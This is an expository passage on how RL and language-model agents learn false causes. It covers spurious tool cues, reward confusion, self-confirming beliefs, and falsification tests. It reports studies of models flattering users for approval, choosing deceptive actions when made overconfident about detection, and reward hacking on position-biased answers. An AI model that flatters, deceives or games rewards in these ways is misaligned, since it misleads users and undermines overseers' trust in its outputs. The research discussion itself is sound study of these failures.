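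In another of their examples, a model learns the agent's habits as if they were facts about the environment. Two states look identical, and the agent's previous action determines which one the agent is in. If the agent chooses one action 90% of the time, the best model of its data gives the matching outcome a 90% probability. The model becomes wrong as soon as the agent changes its habits, as it does throughout RL training.

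### A common cause the agent cannot see

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies correlations that come from the world rather than from the agent's behavior. For example, a self-driving car meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, but both depend on the time of day and on people's routines, which the car does not observe. A policy that has learned to associate brightness with heavy traffic may fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

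In the cache example, the hidden hour influenced both the operators' choice and the outcome, so deciding each restart by coin flip would have broken the link. Here, the hidden factor links two things the car observes. The car cannot produce heavy traffic at night, so letting it explore more would not break that link.

Ding and colleagues built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks with such correlations, trained agents on them with a standard RL method, and then changed the hidden factor. As a fraction of the reward in training conditions, the average reward after the change ranged from 0.08 in a door-opening task to 0.81 in a driving task called Crossing. Several methods meant to make agents robust to small random disturbances did no better on most tasks, and two scored lower on Crossing, at 0.47 and 0.60. Some of these losses may reflect a lack of skill rather than a false cause.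 In the door task, for example, the positions of the door and its handle both matter, and an agent may be bad at combinations it has not practiced.

### Tools called for the wrong reason

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a language-model agent a false cause to learn. The agent could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, which a search helps to answer, and 500 math questions, for which code is useful. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

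In each training run, Yang and colleagues attached one cue to all the questions of one kind. Three of the cues suggested search: a line that looked like a web-index entry, the word "reference" as a tag, and an instruction to put the answer between tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three suggested code: the header of a Python notebook, the opening line of a Python script, and the word "code" as a tag. No cue had any bearing on whether a question required the tool. They then asked each test question with and without the cue and measured

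extra calls = P(tool call | question with cue) − P(tool call | question without cue)

When the question does not require the tool, a positive result means that the cue prompted the call.

The search cues had a large effect. After training with the web-index line on factual questions, the agent searched on 40.1% of simple mathematical problems when the line was present and on 0.9% when it was absent, a difference of 39.2 points. For the other two search cues, the differences were 20.1 and 9.5 points. Before training, no search cue changed the rate by more than 0.4 points, and after training without cues, none changed it by more than 1.8. The code cues, which were attached to mathematical questions in training, had no comparable effect. They changed the use of Python on factual questions by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, and agents trained without cues showed differences of up to 5.3 points.

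Correct answers can hide this fault. With the web-index line present, the agent got 83.0% of the simple problems right, against 84.4% without it, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the needless searches. Training also looks only at accuracy. For a question x, the agent's expected reward is

P(correct | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) · P(correct | x, T)

where T ranges over the tools and π(T | x) is the probability that the agent chooses T. If the agent can ignore a useless search and still answer correctly, P(correct | x, T) is the same with and without the search, and changing how often it searches leaves the reward unchanged. Nothing in training then discourages the habit, just as food reached Skinner's pigeons whether or not they turned. The habit is not always harmless, though. With the answer-tag instruction, accuracy on the simple problems was 81.6%, against 93.4% without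 it.

The effect also depended on how reliably the cue marked factual questions in training. On harder mathematical problems, the answer-tag cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when all the training questions that carried it were factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. This looks like a threshold, but each figure comes from a single training run, so its exact position is uncertain.

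To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The extra searches fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on mathematical questions did not fall. The method works because an unnecessary call now directly lowers the reward. However, a judge misled by the same cue would approve the needless searches. The reported results are also limited to mathematical questions, where the best number of searches is close to zero, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

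### Does competence make shortcuts more likely?

Yang and colleagues explain the difference between search cues and code cues by competence. During training, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical ones stayed at 45% to 50%. They suggest that a cue becomes attached to a tool only when the agent has learned to use the tool reliably, so more capable agents may be more prone to shortcuts. Because the cues differed as well as the tasks, they also ran the experiment with the cues swapped:

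| Questions with the cue in training | What the cue suggests | Needless calls measured | Effect of the cue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy rose) | Search | Searches on math | +7.7 to +39.2 |
| Factual (accuracy rose) | Code | Searches on math | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematical (accuracy flat) | Code | Python on factual questions | −0.3 to +5.2 |
| Mathematical (accuracy flat) | Search | Python on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 |

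Competence was clearly not enough to create a shortcut, because code cues had almost no effect even on the factual task, which the agent learned well. The cue also had to suit the tool. It is much less certain that competence is necessary. No shortcut formed on the mathematical task, where the agent improved less, but that task also had different questions and a different tool. To isolate competence, one would have to train the agent on mathematics until it improved, then check whether it came to rely on the code cues. The experiment also used only one seven-billion-parameter model, trained for 30 steps, with one run per condition.

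What an agent is still learning may matter more than how good it already is. While the agent was getting better at factual questions, training reinforced searches on questions that carried the cue. An agent that already answered nearly all of these questions correctly would get little reinforcement of any kind, because its attempts would all earn about the same reward. It might then be less likely to learn the shortcut, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues predict.

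An experiment on multiple-choice mathematics gives mixed evidence on whether competence protects a model from relying on a shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, which suggests that competence can protect a model when it can solve the problem instead of taking the shortcut. But the accuracy of a Llama model with eight billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, so competence did not reliably protect models.

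Some of these models still did the mathematics correctly. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. By a strict numerical check, it reached the right number but chose the wrong option on 19% of the test questions. An agent's output can therefore contain sound reasoning that its action does not depend on.

This evidence doesn't establish that stronger agents are either safer or more at risk. It is still sensible to repeat tests for misleading cues whenever training has noticeably improved a skill, because the one large effect Yang and colleagues found was on a skill that training had just improved.

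### Rewards that are themselves mistaken

So far, the agent has drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reward. But developers often train a reward model to predict which of two behaviors people would prefer, then use its predictions as the agent's reward. This network can learn a false cause before the agent starts training. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti call this reward confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024).

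In the simplest task used by Chen and colleagues, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings of successful attempts, the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, so still water is correlated with success. A reward model trained on comparisons of such recordings may learn that people prefer still water, and the agent can then earn the learned reward by standing still anywhere. Chen and colleagues limited poor attempts to 10% of the recordings, arguing that real collections also contain few failures. This limit removes many of the cases where the water is still but the agent is not at the goal.

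The standard method failed in six of 25 runs. The main experiments on the simpler tasks used 300 comparisons. Some runs still failed with 900, but the results became steady with 1,500. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the recordings the reward model was most uncertain about and ranking them against others. This reduced the failures to two in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

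Reward models for language have similar faults. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and confident wording among the features that such models may reward in place of quality, and notes that training a policy on the reward can amplify the bias. An agent that writes long answers for this reason may have an accurate causal model of its reward, because length does raise the score. The error is in the reward model's estimate of what people value, so correcting the agent's beliefs about its environment would not help.

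### Questions about the reward, the environment and the data

Most of these questions can be answered from training records, before anyone tests the finished agent. The coin-flip comparison requires another training run, and answering the last question requires the agent itself.

| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Would the reward have come without the action? | Other agents, a timer or easy conditions often produce it |
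| How many actions share one reward? | Useless steps get the same credit as useful ones |
| Does a coin-flip reward produce similar gains? | The intended reward may not be what improved the agent |
| Which places does the agent almost never reach? | A feature that predicts reward elsewhere may fail there |
| Which observed features always change together? | If the agent cannot separate them by acting, more exploration will not help |
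| How often does a cue appear with only one kind of task? | In the tool experiment, shortcuts appeared when this was 80% or more |
| Do the preference comparisons include failures that look like successes? | Without them, a reward model may reward still water instead of the goal |
| How often does the agent call a tool it does not need, with and without the suspected cue? | Accuracy may be almost the same in both cases |

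## Judging whether more experience will correct the error

An agent with a false causal model usually keeps collecting data after training, but this data may not correct the model, for two common reasons. The agent may never take the action that would reveal the mistake, or it may take that action and still learn the wrong lesson because the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Occasional random actions are a good way to get the missing evidence, but they may do little for an agent with the wrong hypotheses.

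### A ritual that costs a little

Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Before pressing it, an agent may perform a ritual that reduces the reward by 0.1 and has no other effect. The average reward is 0.5 for a plain press and 0.4 for a press with the ritual. The agent tries each option once, then always chooses whichever has the higher average so far.

A quarter of the time, the first press with the ritual is rewarded and the first plain press is not. The average is then 0.9 for the ritual and 0 for the plain press, so the agent performs the ritual again. The ritual's average drifts toward its correct value of 0.4, while the plain press stays at 0 because the agent no longer tries it. Only a very unlucky start, such as ten unrewarded presses in a row, would change the agent's choice, and that happens about once in a thousand cases. If both first presses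 are rewarded, the agent switches back and forth for a while and may get stuck with the ritual later, after a bad run of plain presses. Including these cases, roughly 30% of agents get stuck with the ritual.

The trapped agent has a self-confirming belief, a false belief that leads to actions whose results never contradict it. The agent accurately predicts the results of the actions it takes and is wrong only about those it doesn't take, so monitoring its prediction errors would not expose the problem. Skinner's pigeons similarly lacked contradicting evidence.

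The agent will eventually correct its error if it occasionally tries the other action at random. Suppose it does so in one round out of 20. It will then try a plain press after about 20 rounds, and if that press is rewarded, the average for plain presses will rise from 0 to 0.5, which is usually enough to make the agent switch. In the long run both averages become accurate, and the agent presses plainly except in its random rounds. Those rounds lose it an average of 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 per round, while a trapped agent loses 0.1 per round. But the trapped agent estimates that it would lose 0.4 with each plain press, so it will never experiment if it relies on its estimates alone. Its designers therefore have to build in the random tries.

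*Unintended Consequences*, by Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), treats such cases as steady states. In a steady state, the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, even counting the value of what it might learn, and the result leaves those beliefs unchanged. In the paper's example, an invented tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe predicts. If the tribe skipped the ritual one morning, it would see a sunrise it had believed impossible, and in the example it would then adopt the correct beliefs.

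Acting on other false beliefs produces evidence against them. Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their number. People began to breed cobras for the money, some escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor paid the bounty because of his false model, and only paying it could show him that the model was wrong.

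An agent could allow for the possibility that its model is missing something. Halpern and colleagues represent this by giving each action a probability ξ of a surprise, and giving surprises a value v*. The value of an action is then

ξ · v* + (1 − ξ) · (the value the agent expects without a surprise)

Suppose a day with sunrise is worth 9 to the tribe, a day without is worth 0, and each day counts 90% as much as the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 90, and skipping it once is worth 81 if the sun doesn't rise that day, as the tribe expects. With a 1% chance of a surprise, the tribe will skip a morning only if it values the surprise at more than 981, over ten times the value of performing the ritual forever. Doubt of this kind mostly motivates agents that are doing badly. An agent satisfied with its results is unlikely to test a false belief unless someone makes it.

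### Why even curious agents keep some superstitions

Economists call a situation like the trapped agent's a self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything its own behavior lets it observe. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each agent must also be right about what would happen if it alone changed its strategy.

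Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs survive even among patient, rational people who experiment. Their main example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the accused's house, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to rely on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. If people would believe that, the authorities could have taught them that lightning strikes criminals and done without trials.

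The belief in lightning would not last, because young people would commit a few crimes and find that no lightning followed. A young person who tries crime under the river system faces a real risk of drowning, and correctly learns that crime does not pay. Only a false accusation could reveal that the river drowns the innocent just as often. But accusers would have little use for this knowledge, because they can make an accusation only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Fudenberg and Levine prove that under these conditions even very patient accusers may never experiment. False beliefs about events two or more steps away from normal behavior therefore last longer than false beliefs about events one step away. The proof covers simple games in which nobody moves more than once, but the underlying reason applies much more widely, since knowledge about rare situations is seldom useful.

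For example, an agent that deploys software may have a false belief about what to do when a deployment fails and the attempt to undo it fails too. If 2% of deployments fail and 5% of attempts to undo them fail, the agent meets this situation once in 1,000 deployments. If it then tries something new only one time in 20, it tests the belief once in 20,000 deployments. More ordinary experience is of little use here. Staging the double failure in a test system would be much quicker.

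### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner has a misspecified model when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that can choose left or right and considers only two hypotheses. Under one, right pays 75% of the time and left pays 50%. Under the other, the figures are reversed. In fact, left and right both pay 50% of the time.

If the agent keeps choosing right, it gets paid half the time, which is what it would expect if left were the better choice. It becomes convinced that left is better and switches. Left also pays only half the time, so the agent becomes convinced that right is better and switches back. It goes on switching forever and never considers that the two choices might be equally good, although someone watching it change its mind might think it was learning.

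Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis fits. For each possible result y, let Q(y) be its true probability and Q_θ(y) its probability under hypothesis θ. Then

D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ_y Q(y) · ln [Q(y) / Q_θ(y)]

This is the average evidence against the hypothesis, compared with the truth, from one observation. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every result the right probability. While the agent chooses right, the hypothesis that right is better has a divergence of

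0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.25) ≈ 0.144

and the hypothesis that left is better has a divergence of zero. After 20 tries, the evidence typically favors the second hypothesis by a factor of e^(20 × 0.144), or about 18 to 1.

The fit depends on what the agent does, because its actions determine what data it gets. If π(a) is the share of the time it takes action a, the overall misfit is

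K(π, θ) = Σ_a π(a) · D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a))

An action the agent never takes has no weight in this sum. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium in which the agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs give all their probability to the hypotheses that fit best given those actions. The paper proves that if the behavior of agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles in such an equilibrium. The result is a self-confirming equilibrium if the truth is among the hypotheses. Otherwise, an agent can be wrong even about actions it takes all the time.

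One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes poor ones. The feedback has no effect, and each student's performances vary by chance, so a poor performance is usually followed by a better one and a good one by a worse one. But the instructor assumes that a student's next performance will equal the last one plus the effect of the feedback, plus noise. She concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and every new student seems to confirm it.

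Random tries ended the agent's ritual, but they would barely help the instructor unless she analyzed them separately. If she criticizes everyone who performs below average, those students improve afterward by 0.80 standard deviations on average, and she attributes all of that improvement to the criticism. If she instead decides by coin flip whether to criticize in a tenth of cases, but still learns from all her cases together, her estimate falls only to 0.72. From the coin-flip cases alone, she would find the correct effect, which is zero.

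### An agent that cannot imagine both being approved

*Epistemic Traps*, by Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), applies this theory to AI models that flatter their users. When a user says something false, the model can correct the user (honesty) or agree (flattery), and its reward is the user's approval. The true approval rate is p_H for honesty and p_S for flattery. The model considers only hypotheses in which flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

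If the model flatters in a share π of its replies, the best-fitting hypothesis is

θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

and the model flatters if θ* is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of honesty 70% of the time and of flattery 60% of the time. A model that is always honest gets θ* = 0.3, concludes that honesty is better, and stays honest. A model that always flatters gets θ* = 0.6 and concludes that users approve of honesty only 40% of the time, so it goes on flattering. The tipping point is

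(p_H − 0.5) / (p_H + p_S − 1) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3

A model that flatters in more than two thirds of its replies will therefore keep flattering. Being honest in a tenth of its replies would not stop this, because θ* would still be 0.57.

| Approval of honesty | Approval of flattery | Model that assumes the rates add up to 1 | Model with correct beliefs about both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | Honest | Honest |
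| 70% | 60% | Honest or flattering, depending on its habits | Honest |
| 40% | 60% | Flattering | Flattering |
| 40% | 30% | Switches back and forth | Honest |

With correct beliefs, the model is honest whenever p_H exceeds p_S. Xu and colleagues prove that with the false assumption, honesty is guaranteed only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. Rewarding honesty slightly more than flattery is therefore not enough. The 0.5 threshold follows from the assumption that the rates add up to 1, so a model with a different false assumption would have a different threshold or none.

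Xu and colleagues tested models from six families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. Each model saw users make false statements, such as that the earth is flat, and chose between agreeing and correcting them. The researchers prompted it to maximize a satisfaction score and to look at the history to see what earned one. The history always showed its last ten choices and scores. They varied how often agreeing and correcting each won approval over a ten-by-ten grid, and ran ten trials of 50 rounds at each point. The results broadly matched the table. Models were almost always honest when only honesty usually won approval, and mostly flattered when only flattery did. When both usually won approval, results varied a lot between trials, and when neither did, models switched most often.

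These results do not show that the models assume the rates add up to 1, because a much simpler rule would also produce frequent switching when both rates are low and long runs of the same choice when both are high. That rule is to repeat a choice that was just approved and otherwise switch. An agent with the right hypotheses but too little evidence could also get stuck when both rates are high, just as the ritual agent does. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models lack evidence or lack the right hypotheses, and these two problems need different remedies.

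A better test would give the model a long record that includes the neglected action, such as 900 flattering replies, 540 of them approved, and 100 honest ones, 70 of them approved. A model that estimates the two approval rates separately will find 60% for flattery and 70% for honesty, and should switch to honesty. A model that assumes the rates add up to 100% will find 57% and 43%, and go on flattering. The tester could also ask the model for both rates. The test assumes that the model gives every reply in the record equal weight, so confirmation bias could spoil the comparison.

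These tests also don't match the theory, which describes beliefs after a great deal of data. No model's weights changed during the tests, and no model saw more than ten past rounds at a time. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing work that treats learning from a prompt as approximate Bayesian updating. Even if that is right, testing an agent that keeps only the last ten rounds cannot show what it would believe after long experience.

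The second experiment has a similar problem. A model could take a safe 10 points or try a deceptive action worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it was caught. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Prompts made the models overconfident, pessimistic or undecided about that chance. The overconfident models deceived nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk of being caught. This shows that an instruction can outweigh ten contrary results, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training gives models beliefs that experience cannot change. The mathematics establishes that an agent with the wrong hypotheses can stay wrong, but these tests don't show how often this happens in trained models.

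### Will more passive training solve the problem?

Language models learn much of what they know by predicting text that others wrote, without acting and seeing the results. Some AI safety researchers argue that larger models and more text will not remove causal confusion, because the data may still omit the relevant causes. In the cache example, records from other companies would add a different mix of quiet and busy hours, but they still would not record the hour. The estimated benefit of a restart would shift to a new average, but it still would not be the causal effect. Further training on the results of the model's own actions might correct the error, or it might only teach the model new correlations that hold in its new surroundings.

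Better compression can favor the true causal structure, because a large model has to predict many things at once and a few real causes can often replace many separate correlations. For instance, knowing that systems are less busy at night helps to predict deployments, error messages and customer complaints at every company. A network may also infer a missing cause from its effects, such as the hour from the length of a queue. This is a good reason to expect larger models to drop many shallow correlations. It does not cover cases where a true and a false causal model predict the same records, as in Bellot and colleagues' example of the two treatments. Compression may then favor the simpler model, even if it is false.

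Another reply is that text records other people's experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for a reader who did not run the experiment. A description of how a programmer found a bug by changing one thing at a time also records interventions and their results.

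One study tested whether an agent could learn to experiment by imitation alone. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. An expert first intervened on every variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned from recordings of the expert by behavioral cloning. In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test D was the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. It had to intervene during the test because watching the variables was not enough.

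Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the recordings which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape when a different object was unique in each property. Those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose the object with the unique texture. Lampinen and colleagues also gave four worked examples of a similar task to a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The model could apply the strategy to a property that was never relevant in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

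So passive training does not rule out learning how to find causes. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models that also learn by acting to be more robust, and they do not conclude that confounding is harmless. The causal systems they tested were small, and their demonstrations were unusually helpful. In every episode, the expert experimented before pursuing its goal, and the agent learned to do the same. Operators who restart a cache out of habit leave no such experiments in their records, so an agent trained to imitate them may learn only to restart the cache.

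## How language-model agents test their beliefs, or fail to

A language-model agent keeps forming causal beliefs after training. An agent investigating a failed deployment, for example, reads an error message, guesses a cause, tries a fix and sees whether the error goes away. Such a belief rests on what the agent has read and done during the task, so correcting it requires a test that could prove it wrong rather than new training. Lampinen and colleagues' language model had worked examples to follow, but other researchers have left models to decide for themselves what to test, and many of those models chose poor tests.

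### Tests that can only agree

The psychologist Peter Wason studied the same problem in people in 1960. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fit the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and both will fit. Six participants got the rule right at their first announcement, and 21 got it eventually. The six had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

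An agent that believes deployments need a cache restart can't test that belief by restarting the cache and deploying. The deployment will probably succeed even if the restart was unnecessary, and the agent will take the success as confirmation. To find out whether the restart matters, the agent has to deploy without one.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task. Each game starts with a triple that fits four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. It never learns whether its guess is right. Each model played 80 games with 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd" or "descending". A game counts as a success if the model names the right rule at any point, even if it later drops that rule.

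One sample game starts with 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and keeps its guess after getting a yes each time. The table compares these two tests with two others the model could have run.

| Triple | Fits the guess (second equals third) | Fits the hidden rule (all even) | Effect on the guess |
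|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 (tested) | Yes | Yes | None |
| 4, 6, 6 (tested) | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2, 4, 6 | No | Yes | Refutes it |
| 3, 5, 5 | Yes | No | Refutes it |

The last row illustrates why the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected to Wason's measure in 1987. A test that agrees with the guess can still refute it. A triple refutes the guess if it fits either the guess or the true rule but not both. An agreeing test uses a triple that fits the guess, so it refutes the guess if that triple doesn't fit the true rule. Such triples always exist when the true rule is narrower than the guess. In Wason's experiment, every triple that fits "goes up by two" also fits "increasing", so no number of agreeing tests could have refuted the guess.

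Jhaveri and colleagues keep Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad. A few are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and models that wrote out their reasoning did best on the group of rules that includes these. That fits the objection, although the models may also think of cubes and primes sooner. A low ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests is therefore a reason to look at the tests but doesn't prove they were uninformative.

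### What the models did, and two remedies

Jhaveri and colleagues report results for eight models. They count eleven because three Qwen3 models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before each reply. In all eleven cases, agreeing tests outnumbered contradicting ones, and the ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

The researchers also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people, both of which change only the instructions. In Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one feature of the last example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for triples called MED, which do not. A triple that breaks the hidden rule then counts as an example of MED instead of just a "no". The table gives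 success rates for seven of the eleven cases.

| Model | Contradicting tests per agreeing test | Success, plain prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
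| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

With the plain prompt, success ranged from 6% to 73%, and it reached 78% only with the remedies. GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of its games, always on its first guess, so its tests never led it to the rule. The remedies raised average success from 42% to 56% across the six models that reasoned. They helped the other models much less, and Dual-Goal made some of those worse.

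Models that ran more contradicting tests generally succeeded more often, but this correlation does not establish that better tests caused the success. When the Qwen3 models switched to reasoning, their success rose even though their ratio fell. Trials of the remedies are better evidence because they compare the same model on the same games with different instructions. Even so, better tests may not explain all of the benefit. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success by nine points but left its ratio almost unchanged, at 0.37. The instruction to consider one feature at a time may have led to better guesses as well as better tests.

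The ratio also relies on the assumption that the announced guess is what the model currently thinks. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues reran Qwen3-8B ten times from the point of each of 100 announcements. On average, 82% of the reruns produced the same guess, so the assumption is reasonable but some of the count is noise.

Training partly replaced the instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests that a model had chosen when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, but gave them only the plain prompt. The trained models did better on new number rules and on a different task with objects and a machine, though on the second task they did not do as well as models given the instruction directly. The smaller model also became better at correcting itself in mathematics. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems in a 2025 competition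 set, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to rule out chance. In the mathematics test, the model was told when its answer was wrong, so the result does not show that it would have looked for the mistake unprompted.

### One cause or two together

Wason's task is about number patterns, but psychologists have a similar one about causes. It uses a blicket detector, a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule, either any single blicket is enough or all of them must be on the machine at once. Software failures can also require a combination of causes, as when a service crashes only if two settings are both on. An agent that switches on one setting at a time sees no crash and may wrongly conclude that neither setting contributes to it.

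Suppose the machine is on with objects A and B on top. Four explanations fit: only A matters, only B matters, either one is enough, or the machine needs both. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty H is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The expected information gain of a test x is

G(x) = H before the test − average H after the test

If A alone turns the machine on, "only A" and "either one" remain. If it does not, "only B" and "both" remain. Either way, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit, and trying B alone then settles the question. Putting both objects back on has a gain of zero, because all four explanations predict that the machine will turn on.

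GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model could move one object at a time for up to 32 steps, then had to say which objects were blickets. With eight objects there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of blickets and rule. A simple program that always made the move with the greatest expected gain identified the blickets every time, whether the machine needed both blickets or only one. The language models (GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, two DeepSeek models, QwQ and several from the Gemma 3 family) did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when the machine needed both blickets. Some eliminated possibilities more slowly than an agent that moved objects at random.

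Poor exploration explained only part of the models' errors. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the complete record of the program's moves, which left only one possibility, all the models did better on the "both" rule. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on "both" than on "either".

GX-Chen and colleagues compare this bias to one in human adults, who tend to assume that one object is enough even when the evidence suggests that both are needed. Four-year-olds follow the evidence better. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children also explored about equally under the two rules, averaging 12.45 actions when the machine needed a combination and 12.39 when it did not. The language models, by contrast, stopped earlier when one object was enough. GX-Chen and colleagues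 suggest that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

Later results make the comparison with adults less convincing. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) let people choose their own tests and found that their trouble with "both" rules came largely from having to watch someone else's tests. Language models did not consistently do better when they chose their own tests, and they remained behind the best human explorers on "both" rules. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on judgments about two possible causes of one effect. People often fail to lower their suspicion of one cause enough when they learn that the other was present, but most of the models did not make this error. That study involved no experimenting, so models may reason well about causes described to them and still be poor at finding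 causes themselves.

Much of the bias disappears when the model has to list possible explanations. GX-Chen and colleagues had the model write such a list, removed duplicates, treated the rest as equally likely, and told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough explanations, models did as well on "both" as on "either". The equal weights matter because the model's first ideas are mostly of the "either" kind. Jhaveri and colleagues' remedy, Think-in-Opposites, also worked on a version of this game, raising the success rate of Qwen3-32B with reasoning from 57% to 86%.

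None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a current agent can do. The tasks are cheap to run, and anyone responsible for an agent can repeat them on the model it uses.

### When the right explanation is not on the list

Listing possible explanations helps an agent only if the true one is on the list. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the machine's rule partway through the game, and the instructions did not mention that this could happen. They compared three agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 1,085 trials. The first received only a description of the task. The second also had to work through four phases: try single objects, try combinations, review the evidence, and verify the conclusion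 with a test that could tell the remaining explanations apart. It could return to an earlier phase if the evidence was unclear.

The third agent had the phases and a set of monitors. After at least ten steps, a smaller model read the latest messages and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly they suggested that a rule had worked for a while and then stopped. If the score was 6 or more, the system notified the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added a phase for investigating the change.

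The phases produced 94% of the gain in accuracy after the rule changed. The monitors detected the change and kept the agent from settling on the old rule too early.

However, the idea of a changing rule came from the agent's designers, who had written it into a monitor in advance. They had also written monitors for two other surprises, a machine that responds to the order of the objects and one that works only some of the time, but the additions gave no reliable benefit in those conditions. Supplying the right explanation is therefore sometimes not enough, perhaps because the agent also needs a suitable way to test it. For instance, a machine that works only some of the time requires repeated trials of the same combination.

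### False rules from memory

Many agents read records of the most similar earlier tasks before they start a new one. If those records include only successes, the agent can learn a false cause. In the cache example, 450 deployments in quiet hours succeeded, and 360 of them (80%) began with a restart. An agent that sees only these successes may conclude that restarting contributes to success. It could correct this if its records also included the 50 failures. Of those, 40 also began with a restart, so the success rate was 90% with or without one.

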